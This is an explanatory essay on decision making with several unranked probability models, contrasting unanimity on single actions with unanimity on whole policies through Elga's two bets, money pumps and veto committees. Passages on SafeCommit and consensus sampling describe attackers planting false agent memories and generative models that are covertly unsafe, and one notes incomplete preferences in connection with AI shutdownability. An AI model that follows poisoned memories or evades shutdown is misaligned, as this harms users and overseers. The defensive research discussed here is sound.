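# Should an AI agent's models agree on each action or on a whole policy?

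## Agents with several models, and what the models vote on

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent facing uncertainty has one probability distribution over the possibilities. It takes the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have also studied agents that hold several distributions and do not rank them. Each distribution is a model of the world. Every option has an expected value under each model, and these values can conflict. For example, a bet on rain looks good under a model with a high chance of rain and bad under a model with a low one.

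Such an agent needs a way to get from many expected values to one decision. A cautious way is to fix a default, meaning whatever the agent holds or does if it accepts no change, and to depart from it only when the change has a higher expected value under every model. This can be described as a unanimous vote, as long as "the model approves" means only that the expected value under that model is higher. The vote can be on each action as it comes up, or on a complete plan, chosen at the start, for everything that might come up. The results can differ, as an example with two small bets on the weather shows.

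### Declining to average

An agent with several models could average them into a single distribution, but it would need grounds for the weight it gives each one. A weight of 0.3 on a model amounts to a 30% probability that the model is right, and an agent with good grounds for that number would have little reason to use an unranked set of models.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) gives an example of evidence that supports no particular probability. A stranger on the street pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and the question is how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on bags like this, and the situation has no symmetry that would make an even split natural. Several philosophers and statisticians whom Elga cites, among them Isaac Levi, James Joyce and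 Peter Walley, hold that the right response to such evidence is a range of probabilities, say from 10% to 80%. On their view, even an agent with unlimited computing power would have no reason to prefer 54% to 53% given the same evidence.

Elga also considers the midpoint rule, a simple rule similar to averaging, on which the agent bets as if the probability were the midpoint of its range. If the range is 10% to 80%, the midpoint is 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is worth exactly $45 to the agent. But if the evidence cannot support a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45.

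Not everyone agrees that an agent should start from a set of models. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities, and the two bets are his main argument. On the other side, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, write that without information "it appears more rational to be silent than to pretend to have knowledge". They have in mind someone like a government official, who must defend a policy to others and cannot do so with probabilities that others have no reason to share. They grant that the official must eventually act, so they pair the unanimous ranking with a complete one, which compares options by their lowest expected value across the set of models.

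### Bewley's preference and the inertia assumption

The usual formal treatment of unanimity comes from the economist Truman Bewley. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which circulated as a discussion paper in 1986, set out to give precise form to a distinction of Frank Knight's between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. (A companion paper, *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, turns to choices spread over time.) Bewley kept most of the standard axioms and dropped completeness, the requirement that for any two options an agent either prefers one or counts them as equally good. The preference that remains has a simple form. There is a set C of probability distributions, and

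f is better than g if and only if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

Here f and g are options whose payoffs depend on how the world turns out, u is the agent's utility for each payoff, and E_p is the average under distribution p. The agent is certain of what it values, so it hesitates only because it is unsure of the probabilities.

With a single distribution in C, this is ordinary expected utility theory. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) write in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* that the size of the set measures both how much ambiguity the agent perceives and how incomplete its preferences are. A larger set leaves more pairs of options unranked, because the agent prefers one option to another only if every model favours it. Adding weighted averages of models already in the set doesn't leave more pairs unranked, because if two models both favour f, so does any weighted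 average of them. For a range of probabilities, it is therefore enough to check the two ends. The same formula also fits a panel of experts who disagree about probabilities, which is why *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls it the unanimity rule.

Bewley's inequality is strict ("higher"), while Gilboa and colleagues use a weak one ("at least as high"). The two can rank options differently when a model gives some event zero probability. Suppose f pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and g pays nothing in either case. Under that model, f and g have the same expected value, so Bewley's agent does not prefer f. On the weak version, the agent prefers f, because its expected value is at least as high under every model and higher under some. Unanimity in what follows is the strict kind, though the choice makes no difference to Elga's bets.

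A ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked is not enough to determine what the agent does. Lopomo and colleagues distinguish maximal options from optimal ones. An option is maximal if no available option is better than it, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other option under every model. The distinction doesn't matter for an agent with one model, but an agent with many models may face a menu with several maximal options and no optimal one. Unanimity alone does not pick among those maximal options.

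Bewley's inertia assumption fills this gap by giving the agent a status quo, which it leaves only for an alternative it prefers. When the models disagree, the agent keeps the status quo. Gilboa and colleagues give criminal law as a familiar example, since the evidence often proves neither guilt nor innocence, and the verdict is then "not guilty". *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) suggests that in medicine the default might be a patient's existing treatment, which a doctor replaces only for good reason.

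Inertia, or keeping the default when the models disagree, is a substantive assumption that does not follow from requiring unanimity. Two agents with the same models and values will keep different options when the models disagree if they start from different defaults. Someone therefore has to specify the default and justify favoring it. A review of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the journal version of Bewley's paper, describes making inertia precise and defending its rationality as the paper's central problem, and counts three versions of the assumption.

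### Elga's two bets

Let H be some proposition, for instance that it will rain tomorrow. The agent gets two offers in quick succession.

- Bet A: lose $10 if H is true, win $15 otherwise.
- Bet B: win $15 if H is true, lose $10 otherwise.

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. It cares only about money, values every dollar the same, and learns nothing about H between one offer and the next. Its models put the probability of H anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Write p for that probability, and the expected values are

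A = −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p

B = 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

| What the agent ends up with | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 12.5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| B alone | −7.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4. The agent's models give values of p ranging from well below 0.4 to well above 0.6, so they disagree about each bet. They agree on taking both, because the terms in p cancel when the two formulas are added, leaving an expected gain of $5 under every model. The $5 is also guaranteed, since the agent wins $15 on one bet and loses $10 on the other whether or not it rains.

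Elga's premise is that a rational agent takes at least one of the bets, because an agent that refuses both is $5 worse off in every case than if it had accepted both, and can know this in advance. He does not hold that the agent must take both. If p is 0.1, A alone has an expected value of $12.50, compared with $5 for both bets together. No model in the set recommends refusing both, because at least one of the bets has a positive expected value for every value of p.

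Elga then considers rules that someone with several models might follow. Many of them permit the double refusal. Others prevent it by fixing exact betting odds, which brings back the false precision that the set of models was meant to avoid. He also rejects a rule on which the agent forms a plan and sticks to it. He admits that he has no further argument against anyone who finds the double refusal acceptable, as Levi did, so his case depends heavily on how bad it is to give up a certain $5.

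Ranking options by their lowest expected value, as in the complete ranking of Gilboa and colleagues, does not help an agent that decides on the bets one at a time. The lowest expected value is −5 for A and −7.5 for B, so the agent prefers doing nothing to either bet.

### Incomparable and indifferent

Two options are incomparable when some models rank one higher and some rank the other higher. Each of Elga's bets is incomparable to not betting. A small bonus breaks a tie but may not resolve incomparability. If an agent is indifferent between two options, one extra cent on either decides the matter. Adding a dollar to bet A still leaves its expected value ranging from $13.50 down to −$4, so the models still disagree. The bonus has to exceed $5 for A, or $7.50 for B, before every model ranks the bet above not betting.

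Unlike equality, incomparability isn't transitive either. Bet A is incomparable both to getting nothing and to getting a sure dollar, since A's value minus that dollar ranges from 11.5 to −6 across the models. But the sure dollar is better than nothing under every model. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", getting a dollar would be only as good as getting nothing.

Gilboa and colleagues describe a person who deliberately blurs the two. One option pays 1 in the first of two states, another pays 1 in the second, and the person has no idea how probable either state is. When pressed to compare the options, they treat them as equivalent. If they are then offered a mixture worth one half in either state, they may well prefer it to both options, because its value doesn't depend on the unknown probability. A consultant might object that a mixture of two equivalent options should be equivalent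 to each of them. The person can reply that they treated the options as equivalent only as a stopgap, and that nobody should build a theory on it. Elga's bets have the same structure, since neither is clearly worth having alone, but having both removes the dependence on H.

The confusion matters in practice for AI because developers commonly train language models on judgements from people who must pick the better of two answers and have no way to report that they cannot compare them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that a person who faces the same incomparable pair twice may pick at random and so reverse the earlier choice. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as irrational. They argue for incomplete preferences in AI partly because the system would then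 have a better explanation for the reversal.

### Decision trees, policies and the two rules

A decision tree can represent the two choices Elga's agent makes in sequence. It is a diagram of everything that can happen, with a branching point wherever the agent makes a choice or an uncertain event is resolved. For the two bets, the tree splits first on whether the agent takes A, then on whether the agent takes B, and each of the four resulting branches splits on whether it rains. A history is the path to a given point in the tree, made up of all the offers, choices and observations so far. A policy is a rule for what to do after every possible history.

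A policy therefore includes instructions the agent will never use. For the two bets, it must include instructions for A, for B if the agent has taken A, and for B if it has declined A. Each instruction can be to take or decline the bet, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Each policy has one instruction for B that is never used, so the eight policies lead to only four results, which are the rows of the table above. In richer settings, a policy can also respond to news. If a weather forecast arrived between the two offers, the agent could plan to decline A and then take B only if the forecast was for rain. Elga's set-up excludes such news, which keeps the tree small.

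The cautious rule has two versions. Under step-level unanimity, the agent accepts an action only if every model expects it to beat what the agent currently holds. Under policy-level unanimity, the agent adopts a policy only if every model expects it to beat the default policy, which here is to decline every bet. Both versions use inertia, meaning the agent keeps the default when the models disagree about which option is better.

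Two agents with the same models, default and preferences about money respond differently to Elga's offers if they follow different unanimity rules. The agent that follows step-level unanimity declines A, then declines B, and ends with nothing. The agent that follows policy-level unanimity adopts the policy of taking both bets and ends with $5.

### AI designs that require agreement

Some recent designs for AI systems require internal agreement before the system acts, and otherwise have it abstain or use a safe fallback. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a controller for language-model agents that keep a memory between tasks. Memories can be out of date, and an attacker can plant false ones. The controller therefore builds a set of "worlds", each a different reading of the facts, and releases an action only if it is safe in every world that the evidence has not ruled out. Suppose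 the agent has to delete some temporary files and then email a completion note. In one world, the folder now holds shared results. In another, an attacker planted the remembered email address. While both worlds remain possible, the controller blocks both the deletion and the email. It then looks for an easy check, such as who owns the folder, that would rule out the world blocking the action. If no check is worth running, it defers, asks for approval or abstains.

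A world in this sense is narrower than a model because it is a single state of affairs, as if each model were certain. The test is whether the action is safe, with no expected value to compare. Requiring unanimity still limits how much the agent gets done. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulator, where each episode had three to six candidate worlds, an agent that trusted the best-supported world acted unsafely in 41.2% of episodes. Requiring agreement without any checks cut this to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 44.7% of its tasks. With up to two checks per episode, it completed 97.4%, and unsafe actions stayed at 2.6%. These figures come from a small artificial benchmark with hand-written safety rules, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about deployed agents.

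Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, work with several generative models, some of which may be unsafe in ways that inspecting their output could not reveal. Averaging the models is a poor defence because it amounts to drawing an output from one picked at random, which may be an unsafe one. The paper's algorithm also draws a candidate output from one of k models at random, but then computes how probable that output was under each of the k. The user chooses s, the number of models they are willing to assume are safe. The algorithm keeps the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k, and abstains after R failed attempts. With two models, s = 1, and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the ratio is about 0.02, so the algorithm keeps the candidate about one time in fifty. The chance of an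 unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

When s is above 1, this is looser than unanimity, because a single model cannot block an output by giving it zero probability. Kalai and colleagues note that when s = 1, one model can block outputs this way, so an adversary could force the system to abstain.

How much agreement tells an agent also depends on which models are in the set. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports a test in which four language models judged whether software could check a rule mechanically, and a rule passed only if all four answered yes. On regulations, 97–99% of the unanimous verdicts were right, because the models' biases ran in opposite directions. On rules for AI agents, the models shared a bias, and only 83% were right. Similarly, when Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of the set in about 10% of episodes, unsafe actions rose to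 10.1%, because the remaining worlds could agree on the wrong action.

In both SafeCommit and consensus sampling, models vote on single actions or outputs, and the guarantees cover only one action or output at a time. Consensus sampling's bounds apply to each prompt separately, and the information a malicious model leaks can add up over repeated calls. Akewar and Ranjan warn that a long task may involve many commitments, each affecting the next, and that calibrating every step does not automatically give a tight guarantee for the whole task.

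## Requiring agreement on each action

An agent that follows step-level unanimity starts with the default as its current holding and repeats the same procedure for every offer.

1. Someone offers to swap the current holding for a different one.
2. The agent updates each model by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The evidence includes the offer itself, since whoever makes it may know something the agent doesn't.
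3. Each model votes. The vote is yes if the new holding has a higher expected value under that model than the current one, and no otherwise.
4. If every vote is yes, the agent swaps, and the new holding becomes the current one. If any vote is no, the agent keeps what it has.

The test in the last step is Bewley's inertia assumption, with the status quo updated each time the agent accepts an offer. If the status quo stayed fixed, the agent could make itself worse off. Suppose it holds both of Elga's bets, which together pay a sure $5, and someone offers a sure $1 in exchange. An agent that compared offers with the original default of nothing would accept, because $1 is better under every model, and would lose $4. Under the procedure above, the agent compares the $1 with the $5 it already has and refuses, because the trade is worse under every model.

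### The guarantee

No model expects the whole run of offers to leave the agent worse off than the default. The proof adds up the gains from each step. Write h_0 for the default, h_t for what the agent holds after offer number t, and V(h) for what a holding turns out to be worth. After T offers, the agent's total gain over the default is

V(h_T) − V(h_0) = [V(h_1) − V(h_0)] + [V(h_2) − V(h_1)] + … + [V(h_T) − V(h_{T−1})].

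The two sides are equal because every holding between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Under any one model, an offer that the agent declines adds zero to the sum. An offer that it accepts adds a gain whose expected value was positive at the time, since the agent accepts only offers with a positive expected value under every model. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, then by the law of total expectation, the expected value of each term at the start is the average of the expected values it might have later, weighted by their probabilities. None of those later values is negative, so each term has an expected value of at least zero at the start, and so does the total. The total's expected value is above zero if the model gives the agent any chance of accepting an offer.

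Suppose bet A paid $6 more in both outcomes and bet B paid $8 more, which is enough for each to pass on its own. If p is the probability of rain, A is now worth 21 − 25p dollars and B is worth 25p − 2. Under the 0.1 model, A is worth $18.50 and B is worth $0.50. Under the 0.8 model, A is worth $1 and B is worth $18. The total is $19 under both models and all the models in between.

The proof doesn't use a forecast of which offers will come, so the agent doesn't need one. But the proof concerns expected values calculated at the start, and the agent can still lose money. If all its models put the chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.5, it accepts bet A, and then loses $10 if it rains. A forecast of rain the next morning could also give A a negative expected value under every model. The agent would then be willing to pay to get rid of A, even though the rule hasn't failed.

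The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about its final holdings, and that these include every cost. Suppose each swap carries a $1 fee that the models leave out of their calculations. Ten swaps that each seem to gain 50 cents would then lose the agent $5 overall. Accepting a bet can also change the chance of winning it. Elga avoids this complication by considering only bets whose subject the agent regards as independent of whether it accepts. Ordinary bets on the weather qualify, but a bet on the World Series may not if the bettor is playing in it.

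### Changing the models partway through

The guarantee also requires a fixed set of models. Suppose every model puts the chance of rain between 0.1 and 0.4. Bet A is worth between $5 and $12.50, so the agent takes it. The agent then re-estimates its models without any new evidence, and the chance of rain is now between 0.7 and 0.8. Bet A is now worth between −$2.50 and −$5. Someone offers to take the bet back for a $1 fee, and the agent accepts because this is better than keeping the bet under every new model. The agent has lost $1 whether or not it rains, even though both decisions were unanimous.

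The proof fails because the two gains were calculated with different models. Under the original 0.1 model, the first swap was worth +12.50 and the second would have been worth −13.50, but by then that model's agreement was no longer required.

So the guarantee applies to each model separately and lasts as long as that model keeps its vote. Adding a model partway through doesn't weaken the existing models' guarantees, because it can only cause more offers to be blocked. The new model gets its own guarantee, measured from what the agent held when the model was added. Removing a model ends its guarantee, even when the agent has a good reason, such as a string of bad predictions. The expected loss under that model is still small if the model assigned a low probability to its own removal. If it assigned removal a 2% probability, and the agent could lose at most $100 afterwards, the agent's expected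 loss over the whole run is at most $2 under that model.

A model can also keep its vote but update badly. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) restates a standard result, the Dutch book argument for conditionalization. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't update by Bayes' rule will accept some set of bets that guarantees a net loss. The argument concerns an agent with a single probability distribution, which is the same as requiring agreement on each action with only one model voting. More voters could block some of the bad bets, but only if the other models happened to vote no.

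Elga discusses a proposal in which an agent, when it acts, drops every model that didn't support the action. An agent with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 that declines bet A would drop the models below 0.6, since bet A has a positive expected value under those. The remaining models put the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.8, and bet B has a positive expected value under all of them, so the agent no longer refuses both bets. Elga objects that the agent's opinion about the weather changes without any evidence about the weather. If an uncomfortable rain poncho and a suede jacket are both permissible, putting on the poncho makes the agent confident of rain, and putting on the jacket makes it confident of a dry day. The proposal also gives up the guarantee, because the agent ends up with B alone, which has an expected value of −$7.50 under the discarded 0.1 model.

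### Why foresight does not rescue the $5

With its models unchanged, the step-level agent misses the sure $5 from Elga's bets, because it rejects any bet with an expected loss under one of its models. A has an expected loss under the 0.8 model, and B has one under the 0.1 model. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the agent's expected losses but not the gains it can miss.

The problem may seem to be short-sightedness, since the procedure as described compares only the two holdings in front of the agent. An agent with foresight could use backward induction. It would work out what it would do at the last choice, then take that as given when considering the choice before. Each model's vote would then depend on where an action leads.

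For Elga's bets, the last choice is whether to take B. If the agent has already accepted A, adding B lowers the value of its bets under the 0.1 model from $12.50 to $5, which is enough to rule B out. The agent can therefore foresee that accepting A means holding A alone. If it declines A, it will decline B as well and hold nothing. The first choice is then between A alone and nothing. A alone is worth −$5 under the 0.8 model, which rules A out, so the agent still ends up with nothing even with foresight.

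Reversing the order of the offers doesn't change the outcome either. An agent that already held B would refuse A, because under the 0.8 model B alone is worth $10 and both bets together are worth $5. If offered B first, the agent would therefore foresee ending up with B alone, which is unacceptable under the 0.1 model, and would refuse. The two bets offered as a package would be acceptable under every model, but when they are offered separately, the agent can't make accepting the first conditional on accepting the second.

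### A better holding that lies beyond a veto

The rule can also miss a gain that the agent can reach only by first taking a holding the models disagree about. Suppose the agent starts with a sure dollar, X. It can swap X for bet A, which serves as Y. It can then swap Y for a sure two dollars, X+, which it can't get any other way. The table also includes X−, which is slightly worse than X.

| Holding | Value if p = 0.1 | Value if p = 0.8 |
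| --- | --- | --- |
| X−: nothing | 0 | 0 |
| X: a sure $1 | 1 | 1 |
| X+: a sure $2 | 2 | 2 |
| Y: bet A | 12.5 | −5 |

Every model ranks X+ above X, but Y is incomparable to both. The 0.8 model blocks the swap from X to Y, so the agent keeps its dollar.

Whether foresight helps depends on how good the final holding is. With X+ at $2, an agent that had reached Y would stay there, because the 0.1 model values Y at $12.50 and vetoes the exchange. The agent foresees this, so it treats Y as final in the first vote. If X+ were a sure $13 instead, every model would approve of exchanging Y for it. An agent with foresight would then treat the first choice as one between $13 and $1 and accept, while an agent without foresight would still refuse.

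An agent with foresight therefore recovers the gain when every model would approve each later step towards it. The guarantee still holds too, provided the agent correctly predicts its later offers and choices. An agent that accepted Y in the hope of $13 would be left with bet A if the second offer never came.

### What free choice would cost

An agent could avoid these refusals by choosing freely whenever the models disagree. The simplest such agent has no memory. At each offer, it rejects an option if every model ranks it lower, and otherwise picks either one, perhaps by tossing a coin.

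The agent may make a series of swaps that leaves it with something every model considers worse than what it started with. Suppose it holds X, the sure dollar. It may swap X for Y, since the two are incomparable. Someone then offers it X−, which is nothing at all, in exchange for Y. Those two are also incomparable, so it may accept and end up with nothing, although every model prefers the dollar. If it decides each swap by tossing a fair coin, it has a one in four chance of losing the dollar. Over ten such runs, it has about a 94% chance of losing a dollar at least once.

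Inertia stops the drift at the first swap. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler argues that people who cannot rank their options would endanger goals they can identify, such as being richer, if they chose arbitrarily. Sticking with the status quo is the most obvious protection. On this view, some behaviour that economists have treated as irrational is a sensible response to incomplete preferences.

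One example is the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more to give something up than one would have paid to get it. The step-level agent behaves this way. It needs a bonus of more than $5 to take bet A, but once it has the bet, it will not give it up for less than $12.50. The usual explanation of the endowment effect is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but this agent values every dollar the same. *Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, argues that conservatism in acting on incomplete preferences explains the effect better than loss aversion does. It also describes an alternative to conservatism, called being coherently arbitrary, in which a person can settle an unranked choice arbitrarily as long as their later choices fit with it.

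### Forcing and non-forcing money pumps

The drift from X to X− is a money pump, a series of offers that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. How much a money pump counts against an agent depends on whether the agent's preferences force it to make the bad choices.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with a professor whose preferences go in a circle. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the professor also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

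A professor who knows which offers are coming can avoid paying in this version. Taking the associate post would lead to paying for the full professorship again, so the professor stops after the first swap and keeps the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The professor starts with the full professorship and faces up to three choices. The first is between paying a fee to keep the post for good and going on. The second is between taking the associate post and going on. The third is between the assistant post and the full professorship.

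At the last choice, the professor would take the assistant post. At the second, the professor would therefore take the associate post, which is better than the assistant one. The first choice is then between the full professorship minus a fee and the associate post, and the professor pays if the fee is small enough. This is a forcing money pump, because the professor's preferences determine every choice. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over a million dollars.

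Unanimous preferences can never go in a circle like this, because if every model ranks one option above a second, and the second above a third, every model also ranks the first above the third. An agent with inertia has a stronger protection. The additive proof shows that it cannot expect to end up below the default under any model, and a sure loss would leave it below the default under every model. So if its models stay fixed, this step-level agent never accepts a series of offers that amounts to a sure loss.

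Without inertia, an agent with the same preferences is vulnerable to a non-forcing pump. The drift from a dollar to nothing is an example, because the agent could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley traces this form of pump to a 1997 suggestion by the philosopher Ruth Chang.

Elga's bets are also a non-forcing pump, except that the agent misses a gain instead of taking a loss. The agent's preferences permit it to accept or refuse each bet, but if it adopts inertia, it will certainly refuse both. Inertia therefore blocks non-forcing pumps that end in a loss, but guarantees that the agent misses the gain in pumps like Elga's.

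### A committee with vetoes

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for modeling agents as committees in which every member has a veto. Many people working on AI safety believed that any system that avoids wasting resources must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. Wentworth offered the committee as a counterexample. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but it will not trade either topping for the other.

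No series of trades can bring this committee back to where it started, because every trade it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off. No single utility function captures its behaviour, either. Wentworth argued that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit is equivalent to some committee of this kind. He was thinking of financial markets as well as minds, since each trader can refuse a trade, and a market can be hard to exploit without having a utility function.

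The members of Wentworth's committee have different preferences, while the models in Elga's example share a goal but assign different probabilities to rain. The veto works the same way in both cases.

Thornley also rejects the claim that avoiding waste requires a single utility function, but does so by examining the theorems that people cite for it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of those axioms, so the theorem cannot show that an agent without complete preferences would waste anything. The complete class theorem connects avoiding waste with maximizing expected utility, but it also assumes complete preferences. In the discussion below Thornley's essay, a critic offered a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump must avoid circular preferences.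 A committee with vetoes meets that condition. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences falls well short of maximizing expected utility.

This leaves money pumps as the main argument for completeness, and Thornley's answer to them is different from inertia. The agent may move between incomparable options, but it remembers what it has turned down and never settles for anything worse. Having given up a dollar for bet A, it would refuse to exchange the bet for nothing. (Dynamic Strong Maximality, the rule in Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also makes the agent's earlier options count later.)

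Thornley shows that an agent with foresight never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule. Suppose the agent gives up X to reach a choice between P and Q. It would do so only if at least one of them was no worse than X. Suppose also that the rule forbids P for being worse than X but allows Q. If the agent preferred P to Q, then Q would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have given up X.

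Thornley claims that this rule makes the agent immune to every money pump used to argue for completeness. As stated, the rule protects against sure losses, but it depends only on what the agent has already turned down. An agent that keeps its dollar at the first choice in the table above has not yet turned anything down, so the rule allows it to miss the two dollars.

Missed gains like this one later led Wentworth to withdraw the 2019 argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). Its example is a new pizza committee made up of Wentworth and Lorell, whose utilities for the three toppings that matter are as follows.

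| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes prevent them from swapping mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy.

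Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first trade and David gives up his on the second. This might be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of trade comes up much more often than the other. They can fix that by drawing lots to decide whether each veto lapses, setting the odds so that they get anchovy as often as before. If the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, they end up with ten pepperonis in place of ten mushrooms, and John and David each gain one unit of utility on each of those ten pizzas.

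Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences of this kind has an incentive to complete them. They saw this as a problem for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. They discuss some gaps in their argument. The committee ignores the future when it votes on trades but considers it when it signs the contract. This difference makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. John and David must also agree about how likely each offer is. Otherwise, there may be no odds that both find attractive, although the disagreement would give them something to bet on.

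## Requiring agreement on a whole policy

John and David's contract lets each of them lose on some trades because both expect to gain overall. Similarly, before any offers arrive, an agent with several models can calculate what each available policy is worth under each model and hold a single vote on the policies. Bet A still has an expected loss of $5 under the 0.8 model, but this no longer blocks the bet because the vote is on a policy that also includes bet B.

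### Beating the default and being undominated

An agent might require that a policy beat the default under every model, or that it be undominated, meaning that no other available policy beats it under every model. These two demands are easy to confuse, but Elga's bets show the difference. In that example, the default is to refuse both bets, and the agent may toss a coin to decide what to do.

| Policy | Value if p = 0.1 | Value if p = 0.8 | Beats the default? | Undominated? |
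| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Take A alone | 12.5 | −5 | no | yes |
| Take B alone | −7.5 | 10 | no | yes |
| Toss a fair coin: heads both, tails neither | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes | no |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Taking A alone is undominated because no policy is worth more under the 0.1 model, but it has an expected loss under the 0.8 model. Tossing a coin to decide whether to take both bets beats the default under every model but gives up half of the available gain. An agent that only wanted to beat the default could settle for the remaining $2.50, and an agent that only wanted an undominated policy could choose one with an expected loss under one of its models.

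If the default is undominated, no policy beats it under every model, and the agent keeps it. If some policy does beat the default under every model, then at least one policy meets both demands. The agent can find one by calculating each policy's smallest gain over the default across the models and choosing the policy whose smallest gain is largest. No other policy can beat this one under every model, because any policy that did would have a larger smallest gain. For Elga's bets, this method tells the agent to take both.

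Other policies meet both demands. The agent can take A for certain and B with any chance above 50%, or B for certain and A with any chance above 60%. For example, taking A for certain and B with a 75% chance is worth $6.88 under the 0.1 model and $2.50 under the 0.8 model. The agent needs some further reason to choose among these policies.

Some economists drop inertia and require only that the chosen option be undominated. Baldwin (2018), in *Choosing in the Dark*, does so for climate policy, partly because it is unclear what the default is. Inertia favors a weak response to climate change if the default is the present economy, but calls for extreme cuts in emissions if it is the climate in which human societies developed. Policy-level unanimity, as defined here, requires only that a policy beat the default, so requiring the policy to be undominated adds a further condition.

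### Every undominated policy maximizes a weighted average

Suppose the agent has k models and can choose among finitely many policies, or pick one of them by lot. Write V_i(π) for the expected value of policy π under model i. If no available policy beats π under every model, then there are weights w_1, …, w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that no available policy has a higher value of

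w_1 V_1(π) + … + w_k V_k(π).

The proof is geometric.

1. Treat each policy as a point with k coordinates, which are its expected values under the k models. Drawing lots between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them. The set S of all available points is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.
2. Let v be the point for π, and let Q be the set of all points that are higher than v in every coordinate. Q is convex too. S and Q have no point in common, because a common point would be a policy that beats π under every model.
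3. A flat boundary can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. In two dimensions it is a line, and in general it is called a hyperplane. In symbols, there are numbers w_1, …, w_k, not all zero, and a constant c such that w·s ≤ c for every s in S and w·q ≥ c for every q in Q. Here w·s is short for w_1 s_1 + … + w_k s_k.
4. None of these numbers is negative. If w_1 were negative, one could take a point in Q and raise its first coordinate without limit. The point would stay in Q, but w·q would eventually fall below c.
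5. Since v is in S, w·v is at most c. Since points in Q come as close to v as one likes, w·v is also at least c. So w·v equals c, which is the most that any point in S can reach. Dividing the numbers by their sum makes them add up to 1.

Conversely, if π maximizes a weighted average, no policy can beat it under every model, because such a policy would have a higher average.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a version of this for an AI system that acts for several people with different beliefs and goals. They define domination more broadly, also counting a policy as dominated if another is better under one model and no worse under the rest. A policy that maximizes an average can therefore still be dominated if the average gives some model zero weight. Baldwin has a similar result for infinite sets of models. Under certain technical conditions, every option is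 either the best under some plausible model or worse than some other option under every plausible model.

This theorem assumes only that the agent has chosen a policy that no other policy beats under every model. Unlike the theorems that Thornley criticizes, it doesn't assume that the agent has complete preferences.

### The weights for Elga's bets

Let w be the weight on the 0.1 model, so that the 0.8 model has weight 1 − w. The weighted averages are

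both bets = 5

A alone = 12.5w − 5(1 − w) = 17.5w − 5

B alone = −7.5w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 17.5w

neither bet = 0.

Refusing both is never optimal, because its average is always $5 below that of taking both. Taking both is at least as good as A alone when w is at most 4/7, and at least as good as B alone when w is at least 2/7, so it is optimal for every weight from 2/7 to 4/7. Averaging the two models with these weights gives a chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.4, the range where each bet is worth taking on its own.

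The theorem covers only the requirement that the policy be undominated. If w is above 4/7, the policy with the highest weighted average is A alone, which has a lower expected value than the default under the 0.8 model. An agent that picks its weights first and then maximizes the average could therefore choose a policy that is worse in expectation than the default under one of its models. To rule this out, it also has to compare the policy with the default under each model.

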